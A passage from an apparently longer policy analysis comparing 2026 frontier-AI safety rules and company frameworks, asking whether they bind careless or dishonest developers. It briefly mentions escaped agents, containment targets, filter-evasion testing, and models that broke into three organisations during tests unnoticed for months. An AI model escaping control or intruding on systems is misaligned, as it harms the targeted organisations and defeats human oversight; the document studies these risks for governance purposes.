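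Safeguards against outsiders are easier to measure. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that in October 2026 it met a goal set in February: to have an in-house method that found at least as many ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays for finding them. It checked this by comparing an automated system with its reward programmes from April to September. Careless developers need equally concrete goals for containment, such as a maximum time for stopping an escaped agent.

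Anthropic's policy recommends that, once models can automate AI research, every developer should be able to restrain even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive. Few other documents in this field treat a company's own leaders as a possible threat. But Anthropic presents this recommendation as an ambition for all developers and says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

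That reservation dates from February 2026. In its first policy, according to GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger. In its current policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is plausible, but it makes the strictest company's commitments depend partly on the conduct of the least careful one.

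Anthropic can still choose to pause. On 30 November it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Only a requirement would bind an unwilling developer.

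### How outsiders rate the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published by then. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

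The best framework scores 26 points more than the worst, Cohere's, and falls 66 points short of full marks. The researchers took the standard for full marks from older industries, and they acknowledge that part of it may be premature for AI. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

The largest gap between common and best practice was in governance, meaning who decides and who checks. The median company scored 20 per cent there, while a company that copied the best practice on each point would score 75. Only Anthropic described in detail something like an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Banks and airlines ordinarily have both, so a weaker developer could adopt them without solving any problem in AI research. Safeguards against loss of control were also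 poor across the industry. Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take.

These scores measure companies' written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not reflect what the companies do. They add that their criteria measure whether a commitment is present more than whether it is good. Siméon Campos, one of the colleagues, also led the work that supplied the criteria.

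The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D on preparing for threats to human survival.

Both ratings put Anthropic first, yet a few months later its models broke into three organisations during tests, and nobody noticed for about three months. The ratings can show when a company has no safety plan, but a high rating is weak evidence that the company can carry out the plan it has.

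### The current rules compared

In the table, "Partly" under lying means that someone outside the company examines evidence other than the company's statements. A rule that penalizes lying but assigns nobody to look for lies counts as "No".

| Safeguard | Binds the weakest dangerous developer? | Raises its skill? | Works if the developer lies? | Stops a malicious outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
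| State revenue and compute thresholds | No | No | Partly | No |
| SB 53 safety framework | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| SB 53 transparency report | Partly | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Companies' own risk thresholds | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Illinois audits | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| White House accord | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
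| SB 53 incident reporting | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| American pre-release review | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly |
| Chip controls | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Several of these answers are open to dispute.

Accountants usually check a large company's revenue, but mostly only the developer knows how much computation it used in training. A company slightly above the state threshold of 10^26 operations could lie and report a lower number, and an outsider would struggle to prove it false.

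SB 53's framework requirement means that a large company that has never thought about model theft must write something about it, and someone may then notice that it has no plan. That could help a company with disorganised management, but it would do much less for one whose staff lack the skill to carry out what they write.

Whistleblowers are the main reason to think "No" is too harsh an answer to whether SB 53 stops a developer that lies. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify for protection. Employees outside that group can still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations. But a developer can do something very dangerous without violating SB 53, and in that case the general law may not protect employees who report it.

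The EU AI Act covers small companies too, but a foreign one with no office or assets in Europe might ignore a fine. The answer for weak developers could change from "Partly" to "Yes" for companies that want European customers if the AI Office tests the models of companies that haven't signed the Code of Practice.

Illinois's audits may catch a company that lies, because the auditor sees internal records. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who is shown one test environment may never learn of another.

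**The White House accord** scores "Partly" three times because it provides for technical controls, monitoring and outside audits but has no stated way to enforce them. Londoño describes the accord as a path towards self-regulation.

California keeps incident reports confidential, which limits what developers can learn from one another's accidents. From January 2027, its emergency office will publish only a yearly summary without names, so a developer may learn that a company lost control of a model without learning which safeguard failed. The law also lets any member of the public report an incident. Outsiders like those who traced the RubyGems attack could therefore notify the state even if the developer kept quiet, but only if they discovered the incident themselves.

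In the **American pre-release review**, government testers examine the model itself, so a developer can't invent a good result, but it could submit a weaker version than the one it plans to release. The first cell is marked "Unknown" because, as Conner notes, it was still unclear in October which models the review covered.

**Chip controls** restrict physical goods, so they are easier to evade by smuggling than by making false statements. Among weak developers, they constrain mainly the Chinese ones. They offer little protection against misuse by outsiders, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

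Every "Partly" in the last column applies mainly to models that stay on the developer's own computers. For an open-weight model, only safeguards that influence the developer before it publishes the weights could help.

### Is publication enough?

California's slogan, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert advice that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The fullest defence of this approach so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *Trust but Verify* argues that policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If they regulate too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the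 expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims.

John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and says transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

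Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. A legislature that had copied the 2023 version into law would now be enforcing a system of safety levels that the company has largely replaced.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation draws the opposite lesson from such changes. A company can discard a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group objects that SB 53 sets no minimum, so a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. The law also doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model people are already using.

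The statute requires a developer to describe its safeguards and follow that description, but sets no standard for their quality. A company that described its safeguards as "essentially nothing" would embarrass itself and might lose customers, which provides some protection. That protection is weakest for a little-known developer, which may not have to write a framework at all.

The group cited New York's RAISE Act as a stronger alternative because it would have banned the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk. New York has since rewritten the Act to resemble California's, so the example no longer helps. The European Code is now a better example because its signatories must stop if a risk exceeds the level they set.

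The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation also calls it a good first step for transparency, and in October 2026 it proposed further disclosure rules that would make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Much of the group's concern is with Congress. California passes hundreds of laws a year and can correct a weak one, whereas a weak federal law that overrode state laws could stay in force for years. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency set minimum standards, update them and respond to emergencies.

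In its first year, SB 53 did poorly at the task its defenders value most, informing the public. The Hugging Face attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, so the public learned about it from other sources.

So far, SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify what developers report. The state can receive reports, pass them to other agencies and sue for penalties. The law creates no right to test a model, enter a building or question staff, although the attorney general has general powers to investigate suspected violations. A state office that receives a false risk summary would usually have nothing to compare it with.

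*Trust but Verify* discloses that several of its writers have ties to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of them, also helped lead the 2025 California report and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the California office that receives incident reports. Both finished their work on *Trust but Verify* before changing jobs, and its argument has to stand on its merits. Transparency is a sensible way to learn which safeguards large, honest companies use, but it gives a careless company little help in applying them, and a dishonest company can meet transparency requirements by lying convincingly.

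Bailey's point about speed applies less to standards that specify a result. A rule that staff must be able to stop an escaped program within an hour should last longer than one that names a particular software filter, which could be obsolete within a year. A regulator might still have to shorten that limit as models get faster.

### The least covered actor

The American start-up with revenue of $80 million has only two certain duties at home, which are to publish the transparency report and to report the most serious incidents. An honest but inept start-up will publish the report but may miss the incidents, while a dishonest one can publish the report, hide the incidents and expect no inspection, audit or fine under SB 53. Current rules therefore provide the least coverage of a developer that cheats while its revenue is below the states' threshold. A foreign developer below 10^26 operations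 doesn't have even those two duties.

The inept start-up is not much better off, but its problem is easier to solve because it wants to comply. A legislator could help it by extending a skill requirement like the European one to smaller companies. The dishonest start-up would mostly respond to the same requirement with another false document, unless someone also checked it.

This finding is fairly certain for the three American states, because it follows from the wording of their laws, but less certain elsewhere. A start-up that sells its model in Europe has to comply with the EU AI Act, and the AI Office could examine the model itself. The secret American framework might also cover small developers. If government testers examined every model above the compute threshold, a dishonest start-up would at least find it harder to hide what its model could do.

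The actor that current safeguards cover least may not be the one doing the most harm. No public case shows a small frontier developer cheating in this way, though such a case would be hard to discover under the present rules. The companies behind the known accidents of 2026 were mostly large ones that these laws cover, and they had published safety policies before the accidents.
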